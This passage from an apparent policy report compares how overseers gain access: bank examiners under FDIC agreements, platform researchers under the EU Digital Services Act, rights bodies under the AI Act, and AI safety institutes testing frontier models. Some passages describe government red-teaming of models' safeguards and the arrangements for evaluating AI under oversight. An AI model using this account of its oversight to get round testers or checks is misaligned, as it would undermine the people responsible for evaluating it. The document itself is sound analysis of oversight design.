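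FDIC examiners were already at IndyMac in May, so a stronger right to examine the bank might not have uncovered this. They needed the OTS to tell them what it had just agreed to.

### The 2010 agreement

After the WaMu report, the FDIC and the other agencies replaced the 2002 agreement. The FDIC's board approved the new agreement in July 2010, and American Banker's *FDIC Takes Steps To Bolster Powers* reports that the vote was unanimous.

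| | 2002 agreement | 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banks the FDIC could examine | Those rated 3, 4 or 5 or short of capital; others only if they were deteriorating and the main supervisor agreed | Adds banks rated 1 or 2 that the FDIC's own measures mark as risky, the largest and most complex banks, and affiliates of heavy borrowers under a crisis guarantee programme |
| If the main supervisor says no | The dispute goes up to the heads of the agencies | The FDIC gives notice and goes ahead separately |
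| Permanent staff at the largest banks | One examiner | Up to three, or five if the parent has assets of $750 billion or more |
| The main supervisor's work | The FDIC relies on it as far as possible | The FDIC uses it as far as possible, then explains what else it needs before asking the bank |

The first two changes remove the circularity. The FDIC can now justify an examination with its own assessment of a bank, and the main supervisor can object but cannot block it. The agreement also states that it does not limit the FDIC's statutory power to examine banks outside these groups. The FDIC must still use existing reports first, which keeps much of the protection against duplicate work that the 2002 agreement was meant to provide.

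In a statement on the new *Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations* (Dugan, 2010), the head of the agency that supervises national banks supported the agreement but warned against undermining the main supervisor's responsibility and accountability. The concern is reasonable because when two agencies examine the same bank, each may assume that the other will deal with a problem, and the bank may follow whichever asks for less. This is a good reason to make clear which agency has to act, and the agreement leaves that job with the main supervisor, but it is a weak reason to restrict what the other agency may read.

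### How the euro area shares supervision

The euro area has gone further in sharing the work. Since 2014, joint supervisory teams have overseen its largest banks. Each team combines staff from the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national supervisors, under an ECB coordinator. A national supervisor who doubts the quality of a bank's loans can raise the question within the team and see the evidence without first proving that the bank is in trouble.

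But everyone on these teams is a supervisor with much the same job, so the FDIC is more like the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that plans how to deal with large banks if they fail. EU law requires the Board to make full use of information the ECB and national authorities already hold, and allows it to ask banks directly for what it needs. The 2010 American agreement puts these two steps in a similar order.

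Even with that right, the board had trouble getting information from the ECB. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors found that their agreement did not ensure that the board received everything it needed on time. The board and the ECB revised the agreement the following year. As at IndyMac, an overseer that could question the bank itself still needed the other authority to pass on what it knew.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

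The heightened-risk rule would cause the same problem in AI. A biosecurity agency that could test only the models a general AI regulator had classed as dangerous would miss any whose biological abilities the regulator had overlooked. The law could apply the same remedy by letting the agency justify a test with its own evidence and requiring it to notify the regulator instead of asking permission.

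WaMu's borrowers were paying, and the hiring tool was 90% accurate, but neither fact answered the other overseer's question. The answers were in individual records, which in WaMu's case were the loan files.

The most basic difference is that the FDIC started with a legal right of access, a large staff of examiners and a fund that would have to pay for mistakes, while many AI specialists have none of these. Anthropic admits METR staff and has compared them to resident bank examiners, but they are there because the company agreed to it, whereas an FDIC examiner does not need a bank's consent.

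The two banking agencies also had similar expertise. An OTS examiner could understand a loan file as well as an FDIC examiner could, and the OTS withheld the files because it considered reading them its own job. The WaMu case therefore provides little evidence about what gets lost when an intermediary doesn't recognise what matters, as with the engineer's note that only a biologist would have picked out. IndyMac's valuation models are a closer parallel, but the generalists there knew what expertise they lacked and asked for help, which an AI regulator may not always know to do.

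Lost time matters more in AI than in banking. The 70 days that the FDIC lost in 2006 were a small part of a case that lasted years, and the bank's old loans were still there to examine afterwards. In autumn 2026, Google made four releases in less than 70 days.

A bank failure also happens on a known date and has a measurable financial cost. The inspectors general could work backwards from the day the OTS closed WaMu and ask what each agency had known. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects women may never fail in a way that prompts an investigation, so a poor arrangement between an equality body and a regulator could last for years without an inquiry like this one.

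Access to a bank's records is less dangerous than access to some models. If an examiner leaks a loan file, a borrower loses some privacy. If someone steals a helpful-only model with advanced biological abilities, the harm could be far greater. It is easy to defend letting a specialist examine hiring records or safety reports after only giving notice. A central body has a stronger claim to decide where and how a specialist tests such a model, but no stronger claim to decide whether the specialist's question warrants a test.

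## What does researchers' access to platform data show about delay?

In the Washington Mutual case, the other supervisor caused most of the delay and the bank caused very little. Social media companies have been much less accommodating to outside researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives these researchers two ways to request a company's data, through a regulator or directly from the company, and researchers using both have waited months for an answer.

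Article 40 of the Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to study "systemic risks", a broad term that includes illegal content and harm to elections, children and fundamental rights.

Under Article 40(12), a researcher asks the company directly for bulk access to data that is already public on its site, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), a researcher can get data the public can't see, such as which posts the platform showed to whom or a record of changes to its moderation systems, but a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator must first vet the researcher and the project. The coordinator then requires the platform to supply the data. This is a form of brokered access, because the coordinator secures the data but the researchers analyse it themselves.

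Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications for vetted access. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers must first check whether public data would be enough, and the regulator cannot request public data on their behalf. If a platform ignores a researcher's direct request for public data, the researcher can't simply pass that request to the regulator.

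### The vetted route, step by step

Most of these deadlines come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. The two 15-day limits are in the Act itself.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apply, with evidence of affiliation, funding, data security and why the project needs the data | Researchers | None |
| Refuse, or send the platform a formal request for the data | Coordinator in the platform's home country | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons and a new date |
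| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Platform and coordinator | At most 40 working days |
| Give access | Platform | The date set in the request |
| Confirm that it has given access | Platform | 3 working days |

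The coordinator's decision can take 16 weeks without any extension. A platform that then uses every step open to it can add about 17 more weeks, so the process could last nearly eight months without anyone missing a deadline. Either side can also go to court.

The rules limit a company's power to refuse more than its power to delay. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusal, but they may justify safeguards such as requiring researchers to work in a secure environment. The coordinator doesn't have to join the mediation, and its decision stands if the mediation fails.

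Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first applications for platform data. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, all at Dutch universities, wanted TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The coordinator assessed the application, but its assessment was only an opinion. The Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria on 19 February 2026, 114 days after the team applied.

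The team failed to prove that they worked for a research organisation, one of the five failures, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. An official could have pointed that out in the first week, though a translation alone would not have saved the application. The regulator also found too little information on data security, commercial independence, the amount of data requested and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, saying they prepared the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure, and applied before the regulators had issued much of their guidance. They also think a heavy burden of proof is right for data this sensitive.

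The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. There seem to be no reliable official figures for how many they have approved since, or for how long a decision typically takes. The best evidence is second-hand. Bruns's notes on a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, record that the coordinators had not yet approved any (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). An approval would be fairly easy to notice, because the coordinator has to publish a summary of every request it sends to a platform.

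If Weller was right, no researcher had received data through the vetted route in its first ten months. All 49 applications had passed the 80-day limit by the date of the talk, so the coordinators must have refused each one, extended its deadline or missed it, unless the applicants had withdrawn. Weller also described several rounds of questions before a coordinator will consider approval. Applicants may prefer these questions to a flat refusal after 16 weeks, but they still take time.

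### Asking the company directly

Direct access depends heavily on how willing the company is to provide it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, including €40 million for failings in researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision, after Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy. Marsh and Seiling both work for organisations that promote or monitor data access, so they are not neutral, but some of the most damaging details come from X's internal documents.

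For five months after the duty to give researchers access to data took effect in 2023, X had no set process for assessing applications and did not grant any. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. It told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all of them part-time. X sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It would also ask for more detail on one point and then reject the application over a different one.

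X turned down researchers for being outside the EU and steered rejected applicants towards paid access, where equivalent data cost at least $5,000 a month. X's terms of service also banned scraping (using software to collect posts from the site). The Commission found that all of this broke the law, though it did not find a breach in how long researchers' access lasted.

The ruling on scraping lets qualified researchers start without waiting for X. The Commission reasoned that having to ask permission first could itself cause undue delay. X can still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to show that they qualify. The researchers' position resembles the FDIC's after 2010, when the agency could give notice of an examination and go ahead over another supervisor's objection.

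In October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It said their procedures for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Both companies had the right to reply.

Approval rates vary widely between companies. In notes on another talk, in March 2026, Bruns recorded that X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. But approval doesn't guarantee useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call the tool TikTok offers researchers "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

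Enforcement was slow too. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine 17 months later. X then had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the problems. That deadline fell nearly two years after the European elections of June 2024, too late for any researcher who wanted to study them as they happened.

Comparing the two routes on speed alone would be unfair because non-public data is more sensitive and needs more checks. Both routes also had a poor first year. The coordinators' record may improve as they publish guidance and applicants learn what to send, but X's record shows that researchers would still have faced delays without an intermediary.

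### Ofcom's three options

Britain has not yet given researchers a comparable right. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) set out three ways the government could improve access.

| Option | Advantages Ofcom saw | Costs Ofcom saw |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidance on what the law already allows, such as scraping, or people donating their own data | Researchers and companies know where they stand; practice may become more consistent | Researchers bear the technical and financial burden; access stays limited to public and donated data |
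| A duty on companies to vet researchers and supply data, with a regulator to enforce it | A formal route reduces legal and security risks; no intermediary to pay for; timely access to set types of data | Companies may need to invest heavily; researchers don't choose the data or its timing; disputes may be harder to settle |
| An independent intermediary | Clear rules; someone to vet researchers and mediate; controlled access to private and sensitive data | High cost and complexity; data-protection problems; perhaps no existing body with the skills |

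The intermediary could work in three ways. It could vet researchers and give them access to a standard set of data that companies supply. It could pass on requests for particular datasets, much as the EU's coordinators do. Or it could run a repository, either hosting the data itself or providing a single point of access to data that companies host. A repository that already held the data would probably be fastest for researchers, since nobody would have to negotiate with a company each time. But it would hold a great deal of sensitive material in one place, and researchers could only use it to answer questions that its data covered.

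Ofcom expected no single option to meet every need and suggested combining options. It thought the duty on companies would provide timely access. That seems optimistic given how slowly X responded, although an active regulator might have made X respond sooner.

The government has moved slowly. A section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Information for research about online safety matters*, allows but does not require ministers to create an access scheme run by Ofcom or another body. In March 2026 a minister said the government had not yet published a consultation on the rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, saw "little visible progress" almost a year after Ofcom's report.

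An independent taskforce on access to social media data published its final recommendations in September. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists them as clearer guidance on scraping, a more standard way for people to donate their data, and an intermediary set up by law. The taskforce also wanted companies to keep offering direct access, particularly for research that needs data in real time.

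Boutopoulou (2026), the final report's lead author, warns in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the intermediary will take time to build because the government still has to settle its governance, funding and technical design. She suggests improving the other routes in the meantime. If the government made researchers wait for the intermediary, it would add a delay before the first application.

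### What this means for AI overseers

Article 40 will soon apply to one AI product, ChatGPT. The Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A child-safety researcher could then apply for non-public records, such as those of changes to ChatGPT's content filters. But Article 40 provides access to data, so it would not obviously entitle her to test a helpful-only version of the model.

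Most research on platform data can still be done after a 16-week wait, as long as the company keeps the posts. The same limit might be tolerable for an equality body that wants old hiring records, but much less so for a biosecurity agency that wants to test the latest model.

The vetted route has one advantage over relaying questions through an institute. The long wait comes before access begins, and researchers can then query the data as often as they like until access ends. If an institute took 30 days over each answer, its fourth would arrive after 120 days. A specialist who waited 16 weeks (112 days) for vetting and then got access promptly could start before that, and could pursue a fifth question the same afternoon.

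A specialist AI overseer that is a public authority should also need less vetting. The Irish regulator refused Goanta and Iamnitchi partly because it doubted their status, independence and security arrangements, and researchers have to prove these things again for each project. A national cyber agency does not need to prove its status each time it wants to test a model, and a regulator could check its security once a year. A nonprofit evaluator such as SecureBio is closer to the researchers' position.

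Researchers cannot enforce the law, so if a platform ignores them, they have to hope that the Commission or a court will act. A specialist authority with its own powers can press the company directly, but that may not be quick. *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on content moderation. *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks* (Crane, 2026) reports that a court was due on 5 October to hear several technology companies' claims against Ofcom's new data-gathering regime.

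AI law could usefully borrow the EU's short list of grounds for objecting to a data request. A developer's trade secrets would then affect where and how a specialist read its safety tests, but would not automatically stop her from reading them. The EU also requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. Weller found the first catalogues superficial, but even a rough list of an employer's logs and test records would help an equality body that has never seen inside a hiring tool.

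## What changed when the EU sent rights bodies' requests through another authority?

Researchers can ask a platform for its public data without going through a regulator. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act would originally have let equality bodies and similar authorities request documents from companies directly, starting on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and routed those requests through the market surveillance authorities instead.

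An Article 77 body is a national authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body or a data-protection authority. Each country publishes its own list of these bodies, and Ireland's has nine, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC).

### The two versions of Article 77

The 2024 wording, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, gave these bodies the power to "request and access any documentation created or maintained under this Regulation". It did not say that requests should go to the company, but it required bodies to inform the market surveillance authority of every request, which would have been pointless if the requests were already going to that authority. Bodies had to ask the authority to act only for testing.

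The final text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the rules on documents but not those on testing.

| | Adopted in 2024 | Amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask for documents | By implication, the company | The market surveillance authority |
| Who must provide them | Not spelled out | The authority must grant access, and must ask the provider or deployer for the material where necessary |
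| What the right covers | Documentation created or kept under the Act | Information as well as documentation |
| Reasons | None required, but the body must need the material for its mandate | The same |
| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay", with no number of days |
| Systems | High-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring | No such limit |
| Testing | A reasoned request to the authority, which organises the test within a "reasonable time" | The same, and still only for high-risk systems |
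| Powers under other laws | Preserved in a recital | Preserved in the article itself, and a recital confirms that they include asking companies directly |

A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law. It guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, so moving the protection of other powers into the article makes that protection stronger.

That protection only helps a body that has other powers. France's Defender of Rights can already demand documents in discrimination cases, so it can still go straight to an employer. The amendment most limits equality bodies whose national law gives them no such power, because they now have to ask the authority.

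The wider scope may matter less than it seems. The Act requires companies to keep few records about AI systems that are not high-risk, so a rights body will have little to request.

### One request, two procedures

Suppose an equality body wants to compare how often a hiring tool rejected suitable women and suitable men at one employer last year. The table shows how that request would proceed under both versions and where it could stop.

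| Stage | Under the 2024 text | Under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the request | The body asks the employer and the vendor, and informs the authority. It stops if the tool falls outside Annex III. | The body asks the authority. It stops if a different authority supervises the company concerned. |
| Showing a need | It stops if the company disputes that the body needs the figures. | It stops if the authority disputes this. |
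| Finding the figures | It stops if nobody has calculated them. | It stops if nobody has calculated them, or if the authority sees no need to ask the company or asks the wrong question. |
| Handing them over | It stops if the company refuses. | It stops if the company refuses, or if the authority withholds part of the answer. |
| Asking for a test | It stops if the authority finds the reasons inadequate or thinks the documents are enough. | The same |
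| Running the test | It stops if the authority keeps putting the test off. | The same |

The request is quite likely to stop at the third stage under either version. Article 77 covers material that already exists and does not clearly oblige anyone to calculate a new figure. The vendor may have recorded only the tool's accuracy, which in the earlier example was 90% for both sexes. An employer that never reassessed the people it rejected will have no error rates to hand over. If the question were about ethnicity, the employer might have deleted the data, as Article 4a requires once it has corrected a bias. An equality body with its own powers would do better to get the applications from the employer and work out the rates itself.

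IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government about draft guidance on Article 77, suggests a way past this obstacle. A body can ask for a test if the documents are "insufficient" to show whether someone has broken the law. IHREC wanted the guidance to treat documents as insufficient when they lack facts such as error rates by group, so that the missing figures would be a reason to test. But a test with paired applications would still not show how many suitable women the employer had turned away.

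Rights bodies now have to work out which authority to ask. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, solely responsible for many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office is also responsible for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But national authorities still supervise outside employers that use these systems. If one company made both the hiring tool and its language model, the equality body would presumably have to ask the AI Office for the vendor's test results and a national authority for the employer's records.

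The AI Office may use information it collects under its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is unclear whether this limit would let an equality body use the vendor's test results in a case under discrimination law.

The new route might also let an equality body obtain test data, through a market surveillance authority, that it could not have obtained directly. These authorities can demand full access to the data that a provider used to train and test a high-risk system, and in some cases to its source code. The 2024 version of Article 77 gave rights bodies only documentation, but the new version also covers "information". The authority can use its powers only as far as its own tasks require, though, so the vendor might argue that answering another body's question is not one of those tasks. The equality body could reply that the amended Article 77 has made it one.

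### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives two main reasons for the change. Sending requests to the market surveillance authority would strengthen cooperation between the authorities, and the law needed to be clearer about how far that cooperation went and which bodies benefited.

The amendment adds a duty of mutual assistance that binds both the market surveillance authority and the rights body. It does much less to clarify which bodies benefit, because it describes them in almost the same words as before, apart from removing the reference to Annex III.

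The Commission carried out no impact assessment. It described its amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could usefully compare. But sending requests directly to a company and sending them through an authority are two options, and much of the later argument was about which was better. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but the proposal gives no separate figure for Article 77.

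Companies could reasonably object to answering nine Irish bodies one at a time, and IHREC itself warned of duplicate requests. But the market surveillance authority could have spotted duplicates and put the bodies in touch with each other without relaying their requests to companies, because the 2024 text already required each body to inform it.

### What the data-protection authorities wanted

In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. The EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* reports that the two bodies supported a central point of contact because it would be more efficient. They wanted the market surveillance authorities to act as administrative contacts that pass requests to companies. According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), they also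 wanted to stop the authorities from assessing whether a request was necessary or proportionate.

The rights bodies got part of what they asked for. The final recital calls for a response without undue delay and preserves the bodies' power to approach companies directly, neither of which was in the Commission's version. But the final text does not limit the authority's role to passing on requests, and it leaves open who decides whether a body needs the material.

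The Act could support an authority in either accepting a rights body's reasons for a request or checking them first. Article 77 requires the authority to grant access, which suggests that it should take the rights body's word. But Article 78, on confidentiality, allows authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, so an official who has to demand records from a vendor may feel obliged to check.

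The data-protection authorities have an interest in the outcome, since they too are Article 77 bodies. They can also be the authority that other bodies' requests go through, because a country may choose its data-protection authority as the market surveillance authority for AI used by the police, border agencies and courts.

### IHREC's three warnings

IHREC sent its letter on 8 December 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published its proposal. IHREC welcomed the wider scope but warned that the new route could bring delays, refusals and filtering of information.

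The final text does little to prevent delay. It requires the authority to act "without undue delay" but sets no deadline, so an equality body can complain about a delay but can't point to a date the authority missed. For testing, the draft guidance would have judged a "reasonable time" partly by the authority's capacity, which would have allowed an understaffed authority to take longer. IHREC asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks. A fixed limit would help, though platform researchers seem to have gone ten months without an approval despite a limit of 80 working days.

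Article 77 deals with refusals better than was feared in the letter. A rights body doesn't have to suspect discrimination before it asks for documents, so it avoids the FDIC's problem of having to show a risk before it could look for one. An authority that demanded evidence of discrimination first would be adding a condition that isn't in the article. But the article has no procedure for settling disputes, and IHREC thought a body might have to go to court if the authority refused a request by citing confidentiality.

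Filtering is harder to rule out, because Article 77 doesn't require the authority to forward a question in the body's own words or to say what it has left out. The amendment does entitle the body to material in a machine-readable format, which should make it harder for an authority to send a short summary instead of the data. IHREC wanted each body to be able to choose between raw data and an explanation that people without AI training could use, because either can be useless depending on who reads it.

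The letter also recommended a "single, structured national gateway" run through the market surveillance system, which IHREC wanted for notifications and cooperation. This is consistent with its warning about gatekeepers, because a body could use the gateway and still ask a company for documents without anyone's consent. Under the Act, a market surveillance authority must tell the Article 77 bodies when it learns of a serious incident that breaches fundamental rights, and must inform them and cooperate when it identifies a risk to those rights. Ireland has nine such bodies, so one shared channel makes it less likely that an authority fails to inform one of them.

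### The critique after the deal

By June 2026 the Parliament and Council had agreed on the final text. EDRi and other rights groups called the result disappointing in a joint paper. They acknowledged that rights bodies would keep their powers under other laws, but objected that the AI Act now relied on indirect cooperation. They expected this to make access harder and slower, and to weaken independent oversight.

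The first part of this criticism is right, because the new text of the AI Act no longer gives a rights body the power to make requests directly to a company. Whether oversight becomes weaker in practice depends on what other powers each body has and how well its market surveillance authority responds.

EDRi was especially worried about AI used by the police and migration authorities. If such an agency develops a system itself, the system's technical documentation must stay on the agency's premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may read it. That rule was already in the 2024 Act, so it would probably have blocked a direct request too.

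The new route may cause more trouble when the police use a system that someone else developed. If disclosing confidential information about such a system would endanger public or national security, an authority that received the information from another authority must first consult that authority and the police. A request sent through the market surveillance authority could trigger this rule when a direct request would not have.

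### Forecasts about an unused procedure

Both sides were predicting how an untried procedure would work. The 2024 wording never applied, so nobody can have made a request under it. The new wording has applied only since August, and the main duties to document hiring tools and other Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Many older hiring tools may be exempt even then, and older systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's welfare model, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

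The first useful requests may therefore concern the Omnibus's ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. Now that Article 77 isn't limited to Annex III, a data-protection authority could ask for the records of an investigation into such a system. If the system were Grok as built into X, the request would presumably go to the AI Office. The AI Office's response time and the amount it left out would be better evidence than anyone has now.

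### Relays through the AI Office

Suppose the vendor built its hiring tool on another company's language model, and the equality body suspects that the gap between men and women comes from that model. The vendor may not have the information needed to check, and the equality body has no right under Article 77 to get it from the model's developer.

Article 75(3) provides a possible route, which the Omnibus left unchanged in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. A market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose model if three conditions hold:

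- It is investigating a high-risk system.
- It cannot finish because it lacks information about the model.
- It has already made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information.

The authority has to give reasons. The AI Office must then supply the information without delay, and within 30 days at most.

This could help the equality body get answers from a developer in California, because the AI Office can enforce access where a small national authority may struggle. But the equality body has to persuade the market surveillance authority to make the request, and that authority may first need to open its own investigation and try other ways of getting the information. The 30 days start only after that. The authority then has to pass the answer on without undue delay, but again there is no fixed time limit.

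The AI Office also chooses what to send. It must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the AI Act, but the equality body is asking whether an employer broke discrimination law. The AI Office could leave out a record of how the model responds to career breaks as irrelevant to compliance, even though it might matter a great deal to the equality body. The market surveillance authority could not correct the omission because it would never receive the record.

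A separate procedure applies when the AI Office supervises the hiring tool. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, but only if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The national authority could face the same problem as the FDIC.

### The scientific panel's requests

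The AI Act also creates a panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can warn it about serious risks. A member of this panel might know a lot about biological weapons, but the panel cannot demand a developer's test results.

Under Article 91, the panel can send the Commission a substantiated request for information from a model's developer. The Commission may then ask the developer for that information if access to it is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The European Parliament and Council did not change this article.

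The panel is in a weaker position than a rights body because a market surveillance authority must grant access to material that an Article 77 body needs, while the Commission can decline even a well-justified request from the panel. Article 91 also sets no time limit for the Commission's decision, and the panel would have to make another request for each follow-up question.

Countries can also call on the panel's experts for help with enforcement. The European Commission had proposed letting countries consult the experts without going through the Commission, to simplify the procedure. This would have removed an intermediary in the same law that added one for rights bodies. The final recital on the panel omits the proposal and keeps only a change to the experts' fees.

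## How do AI safety institutes connect specialists with developers?

The EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to question a developer, but that doesn't give the panel's experts a model to test. A government safety institute may be able to give specialists one, because developers already let it use their models. Britain, the United States and the EU each have public bodies that do this work, but they differ in who deals with the developer, who runs the tests and who sees the results.

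### Britain's institute works by consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. AISI cannot fine a developer that refuses.

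Developers have nevertheless given AISI considerable access. According to Ticong (2026) in eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased versions, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get past early safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences. AISI publishes some of its results, while others appear in developers' own reports. For example, Anthropic reported tests on AISI's cyber ranges in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model.

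Other parts of the British government contribute to AISI's tests without needing their own agreement with a developer, as the NCSC did when it reviewed the design of Zero Energy. When the government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, it announced that AISI would have a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated child abuse images, and would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Specialists in these bodies can suggest what AISI should test, but it isn't public whether they would see the transcripts or only AISI's findings.

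Regulators have a weaker connection. Ofcom would need AISI's help only with a model outside the Online Safety Act, but there seems to be no published procedure for Ofcom or Britain's equality body to ask AISI for a test. The equality body has particular reason to look elsewhere, because the government said in 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias.

### The American centre and the White House

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both companies have since updated their agreements, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI made their own in May 2026. These agreements are also voluntary.

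In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor also set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring in specialists from across the government. The founding members included the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and CISA, the civilian cyber agency. The plan, a form of brokered access, was for members to share expertise, develop tests and red-team models together.

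It is hard to tell how well the taskforce works because little about its tests is public. Membership evidently doesn't guarantee access to a model, since CISA didn't have access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. An agency can also make its own arrangement with a developer, as the NNSA did with Anthropic.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models before release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order called for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, and it disclaimed any licensing regime. In May, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) had described a plan for intelligence and other agencies to carry out the reviews. That could give some specialists access to the models, but not necessarily those outside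 national security.

The Trump administration's pre-release review covers only "closed" models, whose developers control access to them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The White House finalised the review framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. We therefore don't know which agencies test models under the framework, whether they share results, or what happens if one of them objects to a release.

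It is also debatable how voluntary the American system is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used legally binding export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. A White House official told Quartz (2026) that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners they admit to their restricted cyber programmes. A developer can legally refuse a test, but it knows that the department seeking to test its model can also block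 its exports.

### Waiting behind another government

American policy can also affect what British specialists get to see. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

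*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior American official explained this by saying "they're American companies", and called it the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That precaution is sensible for a model that can find unknown flaws in government networks, but Britain also has networks to secure.

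If two governments tested a model one after the other, the second would have very little time. Suppose a developer shares a model 30 days before release and American testers take the EU code's 20 business days. They would finish after four weeks, leaving AISI two days. Even AISI's quick test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. Both governments could instead test at the same time, provided each was satisfied with the other's security.

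By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The brief episode exposed a weakness in relying on a central institute with no legal right to access models. If AISI loses access, so does any British specialist who depends on it, even if her own agency is not part of any dispute.

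### The EU has a legal power and several agreements

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU's AI Office can legally require developers to give it access to a model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents the Office has requested are not enough to show this. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

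The Commission can then ask for access through the developer's API or other technical means, and can also ask for source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. A biosecurity specialist appointed this way could question the model herself. Her access would have legal force but would still be brokered, because the Commission decides whether to open an evaluation and whom to appoint.

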